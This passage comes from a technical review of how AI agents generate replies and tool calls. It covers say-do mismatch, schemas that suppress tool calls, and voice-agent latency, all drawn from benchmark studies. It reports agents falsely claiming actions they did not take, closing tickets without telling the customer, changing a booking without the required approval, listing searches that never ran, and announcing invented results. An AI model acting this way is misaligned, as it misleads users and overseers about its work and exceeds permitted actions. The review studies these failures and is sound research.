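| The final message marks the conversation as done and asks no question | 67,763 | 84.9% |
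| The agent also called at least one tool that changes records | 64,586 | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 53,697 | 67.2% |

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* uses the last row to report that about two in three failed runs looked complete. This figure doesn't measure how often agents falsely claimed to have acted, because the "done" marker shows only that the agent ended the conversation, and an agent that honestly declined a request would also pass the check in the first row.

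Li and colleagues describe four failures in detail, and they differ widely. In one, an employee with read-only access to an internal application asked for permission to make changes. The agent requested the new access level and got an error message that the employee already had access to the application. It then told the employee that it had updated the access, which was a false action claim. Agents in the experiment described earlier reported clearly marked tool failures honestly, but this one did not. It may have taken "already has access" to mean that the job was done.

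In another case, a customer complained that a parcel was more than two weeks late. The agent created a support ticket, told the customer about it and began asking whether it could help with anything else. Partway through that question, it marked the ticket as solved, and its last message was the rest of the question, "In the meantime?" The parcel was still missing, and the agent never told the customer that it had closed the ticket.

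The replies in the other two cases were accurate. One agent gave an insurance customer a third payment extension when company policy allowed two, and told her that her account now showed three. The other correctly reported the status of a ticket about a missing parcel but didn't put the ticket on hold, even though company policy required it. Both attempts failed the database check, but neither had a say-do mismatch. The researchers picked one example for each failure category, so the cases don't indicate how common each kind of failure is.

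Microsoft describes an even clearer case in which the reply agreed with the tool calls but the action was wrong. A traveller asked to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that required a manager's approval. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, switched the room without approval in 15 of its 20 attempts and told the traveller that the move was complete. The reply matched both the calls and the records, so comparing all three would not have revealed the error.

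Across all the failed attempts, the final records showed a wrong value in a field in 77.6%, an unwanted change by the agent in 43.3%, and a missing record or effect in 25.4%. One attempt can count in all three groups. The last group is the closest to an agent not doing what it promised, but 25.4% may be an undercount, because a field that the agent never updated could count as a wrong value instead.

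Li and colleagues also gave each failed attempt one main label. On average across the models, 79.9% of failures were labeled "tool usage", meaning the agent met an error, an unmet condition or an empty search result and didn't recover. In only 2.9%, the agent gathered the information it needed but never made the required change. The order of the labels affects these figures, because an attempt with both an unresolved tool error and a missing change counts under tool usage.

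Still, about four in five failed attempts included at least one call to change the records, so in most failures the agents did act, but wrongly or incompletely. Generating the reply and the call together would do little for an agent that misinterprets an error from the tool, because the error arrives after both have been generated.

Results also varied between attempts at the same task. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 68 every time. Claude Opus 5 completed fewer tasks at least once (401), but 241 every time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average success rate in Microsoft's results, at 67.2% of attempts. One correct test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will handle the same task correctly for the next customer.

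Some of the failures occur because the check is strict. A single missing tag on a record fails an attempt, even if the user got what they wanted. Errors by the simulated user may also have caused some failures. Li and colleagues used two models to review 19,390 of the simulated user's follow-up messages. The models flagged 6.3% as unsupported by the facts the simulated user had been given, but human reviewers agreed with the models much less often on flagged messages than on approved ones.

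Because the database check gives a pass or fail, Microsoft could also use it to train a model. After 50 training steps on other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B completed 107 benchmark tasks on all 20 attempts, up from 38, and it left the hotel booking alone every time. The number of tasks it completed at least once fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Shin and Smyth's team both suspect that models make false claims because training rewards the appearance of success, whereas this training mostly rewarded leaving the records in the correct state. It made the model more dependable at these tasks, but the published results don't include a count of false claims before and after.

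## Experiments comparing combined and separate outputs

Failures in deployed robots and voice agents don't show whether a different design would have avoided them. A researcher could test this by generating the reply and tool call in a single structured output and with separate components, then comparing how often they disagree. The model, tools and requests would stay the same. A brief search found no such experiment. Several similar studies measure other outcomes, such as whether a robot completed its task or whether a model called a tool at all.

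### Speech and movement in one stream

Gong and colleagues compared GhostShell, their format that mixes speech with XML action tags in one stream, directly with native tool calling. The arrangement of the tags controls timing, as in these three outputs:

```xml
Hello<face_emo emo="smile"/>

<wait>Hello</wait><face_emo emo="smile"/>

<head_act action="nod">
  <move_strides direction="backward" times="3"/>
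</head_act>
```

With the first, the robot smiles while it says hello. With the second, it finishes saying hello and then smiles. With the third, it keeps nodding until it has taken three steps backwards.

The researchers replaced the tags with native OpenAI-style tool calls and left the rest of the system unchanged. GPT-4.1 attempted 15 short tasks in each format.

| Kind of task | Example | Completed with tags | Completed with native calls |
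|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Do three push-ups | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Actions in sequence | Say hello, step forward, say goodbye | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Actions in parallel | Step forward while saying hello | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Sequence and parallel combined | Step forward, then rotate while shaking your head | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One action lasts until another ends | Keep rotating until you have said hello three times | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
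| All tasks | | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Five of the nine failures involved missing speech. When the task was to say hello, step forward and say goodbye, the model requested the step and left the text field empty. When the task was to step forward while saying hello, it requested the step and a smile that wasn't part of the task. Under native calling, the robot spoke only in the task "Say hello", which required no movement.

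Gong and colleagues argue that models fill in only the calls because the interface puts text and calls in separate fields. But models can fill in both. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o could choose whether to submit maths answers through a tool, and 70 of its 100 responses contained both text and a call. GPT-4.1 may be more inclined to leave the text out. The developer who complained on OpenAI's forum about calls without messages was using that model.

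The test setup may have caused some of the other failures. One task was to step forward, rotate and step forward again, and under native calling the model requested only the first step. That could be a normal start in an ordinary tool loop, where the model can request the rotation after it receives the result of the step. The paper doesn't state whether the model got any later passes under native calling. For the three tasks in which one action lasts until another ends, it gives no model output and classes them as impossible to express in a flat list of calls. A developer could get around that by defining a tool that accepts a nested plan as its argument, and could fix the missing speech by making "say" a tool as well.

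The sample is also small, and the researchers had a stake in the result because they all work for LeapWatt, a company in Shenzhen, and were testing their own format on their own robot. They used one model and wrote the tasks themselves to test what native calls can express. A gap of nine tasks, all in favour of the tags, is unlikely to be chance, but its size depends heavily on which tasks they included. In a separate set of 30 tasks, scored from 0 to 1 by how closely the tags matched a reference answer, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.74. None of the 21 models tested scored above 0.46 on walking in a square with 20-centimetre sides.

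Models also made false statements when they wrote speech and actions in one stream. In a bottle-knocking task, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-Seed-1.6 each claimed once or twice that the bottle had fallen when the robot had not touched it, even though they received camera images from the system.

### When a schema blocks the tool call

GhostShell's format includes both speech and actions, but a format that allows only the reply can stop a model from acting at all. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, call this tool suppression. They noticed it in an agent at Focus Technology, where they work. The agent researched potential buyers with search tools and then wrote a report. When its developers required the report to follow a JSON schema, the agent stopped searching but still produced valid reports.

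The researchers then tested six open-weight models and one proprietary model, GPT-5.4-mini. All six open-weight models stopped calling tools when the researchers also enforced a schema, but GPT-5.4-mini kept calling them. In the prompt, the researchers described a US importer that wanted 2,000 reels of LED strip lights, and told the model to look up the company and the industry standards before writing its analysis. They ran each model five times with only tools, five times with only a schema, and five times with both. SGLang and vLLM, which appear in the table, are programs for serving models.

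| Model | Runs with a tool call, tools only | Runs with a tool call, tools and schema | Valid output, schema only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (SGLang) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (vLLM) | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
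| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-35B made no tool calls in five runs, or in more than 200 further queries about other companies and markets. The five runs alone would normally be weak evidence, since a model that calls a tool in half of its runs would make no calls in five runs about 3% of the time. Making the schema smaller, instructing the model to use its tools, and switching on the setting that is supposed to force a call didn't help. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also left the rate at zero.

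Li and colleagues found the cause by following a request through SGLang's code:

1. The developer sends the schema with the request. SGLang passes it to a library that turns it into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every position the output can be in and the tokens permitted at each one.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. If a search is the likely next step, the tag that opens a tool call gets a high score.
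3. SGLang looks up the current position in the map. At the start of the output, the schema requires an opening brace, so the tool-call tag is not a permitted token.
4. SGLang sets the scores of all tokens that are not permitted to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero.
5. The software picks from the tokens that remain, so the model opens the JSON object and has to continue with the report. When the object is complete, the output ends.

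When the opening brace is the only permitted token, the software has to pick it, even if the model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the tool-call tag 0.98. Fine-tuning failed for the same reason. It changes the probabilities, but the mask removes the tag after the model has computed them.

The one error in the explanation is the claim that "<", the character that begins a Qwen tool call, never occurs in valid JSON. A JSON string can contain it. The researchers seem to have inspected positions just before a string opens, since the mask there also blocked the ordinary word "websearch". The error makes little practical difference, because a tool call written inside a string would be part of the report's text, and the researchers searched the text in those 200-odd queries and found none.

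The researchers traced the mask in one serving program, for Qwen's notation. Masking probably explains the tool suppression in the other open-weight models too, though two of them ran on cloud services whose software the researchers couldn't inspect. GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools, perhaps because OpenAI's software permits tool calls alongside the schema. Tool suppression therefore depends on how the serving software combines tool calls with the schema, and an engineer could fix it by changing that software to let the output start with either a tool call or the JSON object.

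A model that can't search still has to fill in the report, and some of the results were misleading. GPT-OSS-20B mostly left fields empty. Qwen3.5-122B entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. Other outputs gave company information without a source. A reader could easily assume that the agent had looked the company up. A schema can therefore turn a working agent into one that appears to report searches it never made.

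### Running the tools first

Li and colleagues' remedy is to apply the schema only after the tools have run. The model can first make as many tool calls as it needs, without a schema. The application then turns the tools off and the schema on, adds the tool results to the input, and has the model write the report.

In the company's agent, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0% to 100%. The agent made five to eight calls per session, and every report was still valid JSON. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, but "success" means only that the agent called a tool and produced valid output, and nobody checked whether the reports were correct.

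The paper gives the overhead as two model rounds instead of one, plus the time the tools take and the tokens needed to resend the request and all the tool results. It doesn't measure any of this in seconds or money. It also compares against an agent that did no research. An agent that uses tools needs another pass after the results arrive, whatever its format, so the real overhead is probably closer to one extra pass, because the model finishes its research in the first stage and writes the final version in the second. A request that needs no tools still takes twice as many passes.

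Running the tools first can still lead to say-do mismatch. The model has the tools' results when it writes its reply, but it can't call a tool at that stage. If it writes "I'll also check the importer's licence", no call can follow unless the application detects the promise and returns to the first stage.

### Schemas that include the action

The schemas in these experiments had no field for the action, but a schema for single-pass structured output does. In the reminder agent's format, the model writes the reply and then fills in "action", where the permitted values include "create_reminder". This value is ordinary JSON that the mask permits, and the application sets the reminder when it reads the field. The model doesn't need the native tool-call tag, so the mechanism behind tool suppression doesn't make the action impossible.

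Li and colleagues didn't test such a schema, so this conclusion is inferred from the mechanism rather than measured. Their closest evidence is a few outputs in which a model wrote `"need_search": true` and listed the tools it required, but no search followed. The same kind of mask still let the model write in a JSON field that a search was needed. If the application had treated that field as an instruction, the search would have run. The paper doesn't report how often such outputs occurred.

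Their production schema includes a field called "tools_used", which the model fills in with the names of tools. The field can look like one that starts actions, but it only describes them. With native calls blocked, any tool named there would be a false action claim.

The model can still choose "none", and it may choose less sensibly than it would with native calls, because it was trained on the native notation and learns about the action field only from the schema and the prompt. Developers can avoid some confusion by defining each action in only one place. If an agent has both a native reminder tool and a reminder value in the schema, the mask may block the native tool while the model is unlikely to use the schema value.

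### Selecting tools in plain language

*Natural Language Tools*, from October 2025, goes in the opposite direction and takes tool selection out of structured formats altogether. A selector model receives a plain-language list of tools. It writes a short thought, then names every tool and marks each one YES or NO. For the reminder agent, its output might be:

```text
Thinking: The user wants a reminder for tomorrow.
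Create reminder - YES
List reminders - NO
Talk to a human - NO
Assessment finished.
```

Simple text-matching software reads the list and runs the tools marked YES. A separate step then writes the reply.

The researchers compared the selector with native tool calling in ten models. They wrote 16 messages to a music venue's customer service agent, which had seven tools, and 16 to a mental health support agent, which had eight. They ran each message five times in each format with the original prompts and five times with reworded ones, for 6,400 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools.

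Accuracy rose from 69.1% with native calls to 87.5% with the plain-language list. Open-weight models gained more, rising from 58.7% to 84.8%, while proprietary models rose from 79.6% to 90.2%. Kimi K2 went from 40% to 90% and GPT-5 from 86% to 92%. The gain was smaller with the reworded prompts (15.4 points) than with the original ones (21.2 points), so careful prompt writing may account for part of it.

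The rest is hard to attribute to any one change. The selector's prompt asks for a thought first and forces the model to consider every tool by name. The selector also has only one task, whereas a model using native calls may write a reply as well. The paper proposes five explanations, including a lighter format, fewer simultaneous tasks and a shorter input, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

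The scoring may also have favoured the list. Each trial was a single request to the model, and 14 of the 32 messages required more than one tool. A model that calls one tool and waits for the result before calling the next would fail those trials, even though it could complete the job in a real conversation. The paper reports that native calling failed more often on messages that needed several tools. Kimi K2's 40% may partly reflect calling tools one at a time rather than a poor understanding of the requests.

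None of the tools took arguments, so a selector could correctly choose the reminder tool without having to state a time. More importantly, the researchers scored only the selection and didn't compare replies with tool calls. The 18.4-point gain therefore shows that the selector chose tools more accurately, but not whether the agent would then describe its actions correctly. In the full design, the agent writes its reply after the tools have run, which should help it report results. As in the two-stage remedy, however, if that reply promised a new action, there would be no tool call to carry it out.

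### One model or a pipeline

*Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues*, published in November 2025, compares a single model with a pipeline. The researchers built TACT, a dataset of conversations that move between tasks, such as booking a hotel, and casual talk. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write a function name for each task request and a response to the user in one generation.

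In the pipeline version, the same trained model first classifies the user's message as task-related or casual. It then writes the responses to task-related messages, while GPT-4o-mini writes the casual replies. The two versions therefore differ only in which model writes the casual replies. Both score 98.95% for recognising the type of message and 96.35% for identifying the task, because the pipeline takes these results directly from the single model. An automatic judge preferred the single model's casual replies to GPT-4o's in 23.16% of comparisons, and the pipeline's in 24.32%. That difference is too small to favour either design.

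The paper concludes that one model can replace the pipeline, mainly because another version of the single model reached 40.86%. But the researchers had given that version, and not the pipeline, extra training on 3,009 pairs of better and worse responses, so the result is stronger evidence for the extra training than for using one model.

They also tried a pipeline with a truly separate classifier, built on BERT, a much smaller and older language model. It recognised the message type in 77.45% of cases, compared with 98.95% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Errors at this step could easily lead to broken promises. If the classifier mistakes "Could you sort out a room for Friday?" for small talk, the request goes to a component that can chat about the booking but can't make it. However, the BERT classifier was smaller as well as separate, so a larger separate classifier might have done as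 well as the single model.

TACT's function calls are labels for what the user wants, and the model writes its response before any lookup could return a result. In one training example, a user asks whether a hotel has free Wi-Fi. Both candidate responses name the hotel search function and then say that the hotel has it. The researchers' judge preferred the response that also offered to book a room. The function and the reply match, but the reply can't be based on search results. This kind of training could make a model more confident about results it doesn't have.

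In *UniConv*, Mo, Gao and colleagues (2025) likewise trained one model to do two jobs that usually go to separate models, searching for documents and writing answers from them. They report that joint training improved both. The model searches by turning the conversation into a list of numbers and comparing it with stored documents, so it makes no tool call that the answer could contradict.

### Whether strict formats make answers worse

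A combined format would not be worth using if it made replies and actions agree more often but caused the model to make more mistakes. In June 2026, Fan tested whether JSON output affected accuracy on maths, logic and knowledge questions. On easy school maths, JSON changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in each of the four models. On 100 hard competition problems, the results varied widely. The table shows average accuracy over three runs.

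| Model | Free text | Detailed instructions, free text | Detailed instructions, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The middle column is a control in which the prompt asks for the same content as the JSON version, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step, but not the JSON format. The longer instructions lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the format lowered it by another 28.

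The two smaller models lost accuracy for different reasons. Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing the JSON, which a developer can fix by raising the token limit. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens and none of its answers were cut off. Fan attributes this to reasoning and formatting competing for limited capacity, so a format does little harm on easy tasks and more on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. In a further test on harder competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, or 7 problems out of 133.

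Letting the model reason first recovered most of the loss. In one set of runs, Haiku scored 89.0% with no JSON, 54.3% when it reasoned and wrote JSON at the same time, and 82.0% when it worked in ordinary text and then put its solution into JSON. GPT-4o-mini recovered a similar proportion of its loss.

The worst result came when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a native tool call. Accuracy fell to 10% because the model wrote only the call's arguments and skipped the reasoning. In the same comparison, free text scored 60%, and the provider's light JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields, scored 51%. This suggests that whether the model can write out its reasoning matters more than whether the output is JSON or a native call.

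Earlier studies differ on the size of the effect. According to Fan's summary, one found that enforcing a schema lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, another found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and a third found that most proprietary models lost little or nothing. Fan's idea of spare capacity could reconcile these results, but it is still tentative because it is based on only four main models.

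The large losses probably don't apply to simple agent requests. Fan's JSON condition required a long, structured solution to a difficult problem, while a reminder needs one sentence and a time. Fan's format was also specified only in the prompt, with no software enforcing it token by token. The restaurant-order test described earlier is closer to an agent's work and enforced the format, and the schema made no clear difference to the strongest model's accuracy. The risk is greater when a request requires some reasoning, such as a reminder for the last working day of every month.

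### What each experiment changed

These studies are hard to combine because most of them changed more than one thing at a time, and none counted say-do mismatches.

| Comparison | Format | Passes | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostShell and native calls | Tags in one stream, or separate fields | Not stated for native calls | Same | Task completed |
| Tools with and without a schema | Schema added to native calls | Same | Same | Any tool called |
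| Schema throughout or only at the end | Schema applied later | One round, or two | Same | Tool called and output valid |
| Natural Language Tools and native calls | YES/NO list, or native calls | One scored in each; the full design adds a reply step | Same | Right tools selected |
| TACT's single model and pipeline | Same for tasks | One, or two for casual replies | One, or two | Preference for casual replies |
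| Fan's free text and JSON | Free text, or JSON | Same | Same | Correct answer |

The test of tools with and without a schema is the cleanest because it changes only one setting. But both conditions use native tool calling, with a schema for the reply added in one, so neither is single-pass structured output. GhostShell's tags are closer to that design because they put speech and actions in one output, but the arrangement of the tags also let the model control timing, which native calls did not allow.

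A better experiment would change one thing at a time. It could start by running one model twice on the same message, once to write the reply and once to choose the tool call, without giving either run the other's output. Giving the finished reply to the tool-call run would then show how much conditioning helps. Merging the two runs into one JSON output would show whether a single pass helps further, and replacing the JSON with native tool calling would show the effect of the format. If the probability argument is right, the largest improvement should come from giving the tool-call run the reply.

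Such an experiment would need a large sample, because unanchored promises were rare in the reminder benchmark when the agent had a scheduler. Researchers would need about 2,300 responses for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between mismatch rates of 2% and 1%.

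## How each design affects response time

Generating the reply and the tool call together also changes how long the user waits. "Response time" can mean the time until the user gets the first word, until the application has a complete tool call, or until the agent starts a reply that reports the tool's result. A design can be fast by one measure and slow by another.

### A worked example

Suppose a model takes 300 ms to read its prompt and then generates 80 tokens a second. A 40-token action takes 0.5 s to generate, and a 60-token reply takes 0.75 s. These illustrative figures leave out the time for the network, speech recognition, speech synthesis and the few tokens used for field names.

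If the model generates the tool call first, the user gets the first word of the reply at 0.8 s, after the model has processed the prompt and generated the call. If the model generates the reply first, the first word arrives at 0.3 s, but the tool call isn't complete until 1.55 s.

In a decoupled pipeline, a tool classifier that outputs 10 tokens finishes at 0.425 s. If a reply model then reads the prompt with the classifier's choice added, the reply's first word arrives at 0.725 s. If the two models run in parallel, the reply's first word arrives at 0.3 s.

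The last column of the table assumes that the tool takes 0.5 s, that the application starts it as soon as the call is complete, and that a new pass then needs 300 ms to read the result.

| Design | First word | Tool call complete | First word of a reply that reports the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, action then reply | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.6 s |
| One pass, reply then action | 0.3 s | 1.55 s | 2.35 s |
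| One pass, 8-token announcement then action | 0.3 s | 0.9 s | 1.7 s |
| Classifier, then reply model | 0.725 s | 0.425 s | 1.225 s |
| Classifier and reply model in parallel | 0.3 s | 0.425 s | 1.225 s |

A single pass saves a model call but doesn't necessarily produce the first word soonest. The parallel pipeline does at least as well as every other design in all three columns. It is also the design in which neither component receives the other's output, so it offers the least protection against mismatches.

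The classifier is fast partly because its output is short. Ten tokens are enough to name create_reminder but probably not to include a date and time. If the classifier had to generate the full 40-token call, it would finish at 0.8 s and the reply model's first word would arrive at 1.1 s, later than in a single pass that generates the action first.

Reply-first output delays the tool call only by the time it takes to generate the reply, so a short reply adds little delay. Writing "I'll set that now" before the call adds 0.1 s, and a five-token decision label at the start of the output would add about 0.06 s.

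In a voice agent, a long reply does less harm than the table suggests, because speaking text takes much longer than generating it. Sixty tokens are roughly 45 words, which take about 18 seconds to say. The tool call is complete at 1.55 seconds, when the agent has barely started its first sentence. But the user may have to listen to the rest of the reply before hearing the result.

### Reading the output before it is complete

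The reply-first design delivers the first word at 0.3 s only if the application can use the output while the model is still generating it. With an ordinary JSON parser, which needs the whole object, the first word would arrive at 1.55 s whichever field came first.

A streaming parser for JSON has to work on unfinished text, as GhostShell's parser for XML tags does. It must track which field the model is filling in and pass on only the text inside "reply". It also has to convert escape sequences, such as a backslash followed by a quotation mark, which can be split between two tokens. A speech synthesizer usually works better with a phrase than with a single token, so the application may hold back the first few words.

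The application should, however, wait for the complete tool call before running it, because a time that has arrived only as far as "2026-10-02T1" could become 10:00 or 19:00.

Streaming also prevents the application from retracting a reply. If the model reaches its length limit after the reply but before the action, the user has already heard "I'll remind you at 9" and no call follows. Without streaming, the application could discard the incomplete output and try again.

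### Phone calls with three voice agents

Several studies have timed voice agents that use tools. The systems they compare differ in their models, speech software and network connections, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the output format. But they show how much time tool calls add in practice.

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compares three agents that negotiate freight rates with trucking companies. Two were cascades, in which separate programs handle speech recognition, language and speech synthesis. The researchers built one with the Pipecat framework and the other with LiveKit. The third agent used GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that listens and speaks without separate stages. A program played the same recordings of one speaker to all three agents, in 77 calls each, and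 measured the wait on the listener's side. The times in the table are medians.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sound | 2.60 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |
| Start of the actual response | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| The same, without a tool call | 1.81 s | 2.11 s | 2.15 s |
| The same, with a tool call | 2.81 s | 3.23 s | 3.07 s |
| Responses with a tool call | 65% | 65% | 33% |

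A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 s in each system, more than any difference between the systems. This estimate is rough because the models chose when to call a tool, and responses with tool calls may have been slower for other reasons. GPT-Live's overall median is low largely because it used tools less often, and Pipecat was faster than GPT-Live when neither called a tool.

The response time also depends on where it is measured. OpenAI publishes 0.8 s for GPT-Live, and the model's own timestamps match that figure, but the listener waited three times as long. Most of the difference was the time the audio spent travelling through the network and OpenAI's service. LiveKit's own figure was 22% below the wait the researchers measured.

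The study also compared what the agents said with what they did. In the two cascades, Pipecat and LiveKit, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the replies and made the tool calls. GPT-Live handed its tool calls to GPT-4.1-mini and could keep talking in the meantime. One tool was meant to record any extra the agent offered instead of money, such as priority for the next available route. GPT-Live offered these extras aloud about as often as the cascades did, but it called the tool only 31 times, against 122 for Pipecat and 123 for LiveKit. It offered at least one unrecorded extra in 61 of its 77 phone calls, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit.

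The probability argument would predict this for a system that separates speaking from acting. But the speaking models also differed, GPT-Live ran 18 days later, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not test these counts statistically. They suggest that a model that speaks while it waits can say things the tool has not approved. GPT-Live did start speaking early in 65% of the responses that had to wait for a price or compensation result. But early speech can't be the whole explanation, because the tool was used only 31 times, so at least 30 of the 61 phone calls contained no request to record an extra.

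The cascades had a different timing problem, which appeared in a separate test where the program said "ok" or "uh-huh" while the agent was talking. One Pipecat agent had got as far as "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen..." when it heard "Ok", and it registered a deal at 16,500 pesos. The conversation log already contained the agent's full message, which ended by asking whether they had a deal, so the "Ok" looked like an answer to that question. The action matched the reply the model had generated but not the part the listener had heard. In 15 such calls with each system, Popoca Moran and colleagues counted three deals closed this way by Pipecat, two by LiveKit and none by GPT-Live.

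### Other tests of voice agents

The extra time for a tool call varies between systems and is not always a second. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice agents on simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare HR department and an IT help desk. Every agent was slower on turns with a tool call, but the average difference ranged from about 0.15 s for a cascade built on Qwen3.5-27B to 5.6 s for Ultravox. GPT-Realtime-1.5 took 1.01 s without tools and 2.40 s with them.

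The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on turns with a tool call, and the two that took less than 2.7 seconds were less accurate. The choice of model can therefore affect response time far more than the order of the fields, which changes it by half a second in the worked example.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured all three kinds of response time in six systems, using 100 recordings of people making requests with hesitations and corrections. The simulated tools returned results immediately, so the averages below include no time for running them.

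| System | First word | First tool call | Answer | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 6.36 s | 3.89 s | 6.89 s | 60% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 7.03 s | 4.61 s | 7.26 s | 49% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 3.95 s | 2.21 s | 4.25 s | 54% |
| Grok | 5.97 s | 0.63 s | 6.65 s | 43% |
| Ultravox | 3.88 s | 6.01 s | 8.40 s | 41% |
| Cascade with GPT-4o | 8.78 s | 3.15 s | 10.12 s | 45% |

Ultravox behaves like a reply-first design. It had the fastest first word and the slowest tool call, because 88% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". It also talked over the user in 47.9% of cases. Grok, by contrast, often called a tool before the user had finished speaking, but its first word still took about six seconds.

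Calling a tool early is risky when people correct themselves. One user asked for a flight to Rome and then changed the destination to Milan. Gemini Live 3.1 had already searched for flights to Rome, more than two seconds before the user finished speaking.

Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest to answer, but it said nothing in 22 of the 100 recordings. In 86% of those cases it still called tools, which is an extreme form of an unmentioned action because the user would not have known that the agent had done anything.

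When a request needs several tools, how the agent schedules them can matter more than how long it takes to generate a call. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents on requests that needed five tools at once, with the tools set to take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 s. Four agents started the tools together, after an average of 4.73 to 6.64 s. GPT-Realtime-1.5 waited for each result before making the next call, so it averaged 37.37 s, compared with 1.88 s for requests that needed one tool.

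Grok started the tools together but still took an average of 51.16 s to announce a result after the tool had finished, because its interface requires all outstanding results before the agent can continue speaking. The exact figures depend on the tool durations the researchers chose, but real tools could cause the same kind of delay. A single-pass schema with room for only one action would force an agent to start tools one at a time, as GPT-Realtime-1.5 does, so developers should allow a list of actions.

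GPT-Realtime-1.5 was slow at scheduling, but when users changed their requests while the tools were running, it adapted and announced all the required results more reliably than the other agents. After such changes, Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results for tools that were still running, even though they had made the right calls.

### Small classifiers

The classifier in the worked example is a language model, but a decoupled pipeline can use a much smaller classifier. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared ways of sorting a user's message into an intent, such as checking an account balance. Claude Haiku 4.5, called over the internet, took a median of 981 ms per message, and one message in twenty took at least 1,787 ms. RoBERTa, a small model trained for the task and run locally, took 2.4 ms. A simple classifier based on word counts took less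 than 0.1 ms.

The response times for Claude include time spent on the network and in the provider's service, while those for the others don't, so the comparison doesn't show the difference in computation alone. It also covers only choosing an intent, not writing a reply or filling in the arguments of a tool call.

However, the application in the worked example could run a classifier this fast first and give its choice to the reply model. The reply would then depend on the chosen action, and its first word would still arrive at about 0.3 s.

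The classifier's accuracy depends on the requests. On questions about flights, RoBERTa was correct 95.9% of the time and Claude 84.1%. On a broader set with 150 intents, they were about equal (89.1% and 88.5%). But when a message fitted none of the intents, RoBERTa recognised this only 58.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for Claude. In an agent, the classifier could match such a message to a tool while the reply model correctly declined the request.

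A trained classifier also can't choose a tool that was missing from its training data. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the 150 intents, and it scored 0% on the other half. Claude scored 93.9% on that half when given the list of intent names. If developers add a reminder tool but mention it only in the reply model's prompt, the agent will start promising reminders, but the classifier won't be able to choose the tool that sets them.

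### Speech and actions in parallel

A model that generates speech and actions side by side doesn't have to put one before the other. According to *DuplexSLA*, calling a tool before speaking delays the speech, calling it afterwards delays the action, and putting the call in the middle of the stream that produces the speech tends to break up the sentence.

In each 160-millisecond step, DuplexSLA receives a short piece of the user's audio, generates a piece of its own speech, and can then add up to ten tokens to its separate action channel. A longer call continues in the following steps, and later calls wait in a queue. The 40-token action from the worked example would take four steps, or 0.64 s, and the agent could talk throughout. Each step depends on the speech and action text from earlier steps, so each channel can influence the other.

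The researchers compared the model with a pipeline in which speech recognition passes a transcript to a language model that makes the tool calls. In each of the 900 test cases, the user asked for one action, asked for several, or made a short unrelated request while the agent was talking.

| Kind of request | DuplexSLA: correct | Delay | Pipeline: correct | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 85.67% | 0.67 s | 89.33% | 2.33 s |
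| Several actions | 75.00% | 0.68 s | 89.33% | 4.71 s |
| Request while the agent is talking | 96.00% | 0.57 s | 95.33% | 1.27 s |
| Average | 85.56% | 0.64 s | 91.33% | 2.77 s |

DuplexSLA matched the pipeline's accuracy only on requests made while the agent was talking, though the paper concludes that it does so in general. On requests for several actions, where it saved the most time, it was 14 points less accurate than the pipeline. The model was also trained on just 50 functions for cars and smart homes, so the results may not apply to agents with many unfamiliar tools.

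The scoring covered the function, its arguments and its timing, but not whether the agent's speech matched the call. Speech and actions can disagree even when they are on the same timeline. At 0.3 s the agent may already be saying "I'll play some music" when the call to play it is only half written.

### Filler phrases

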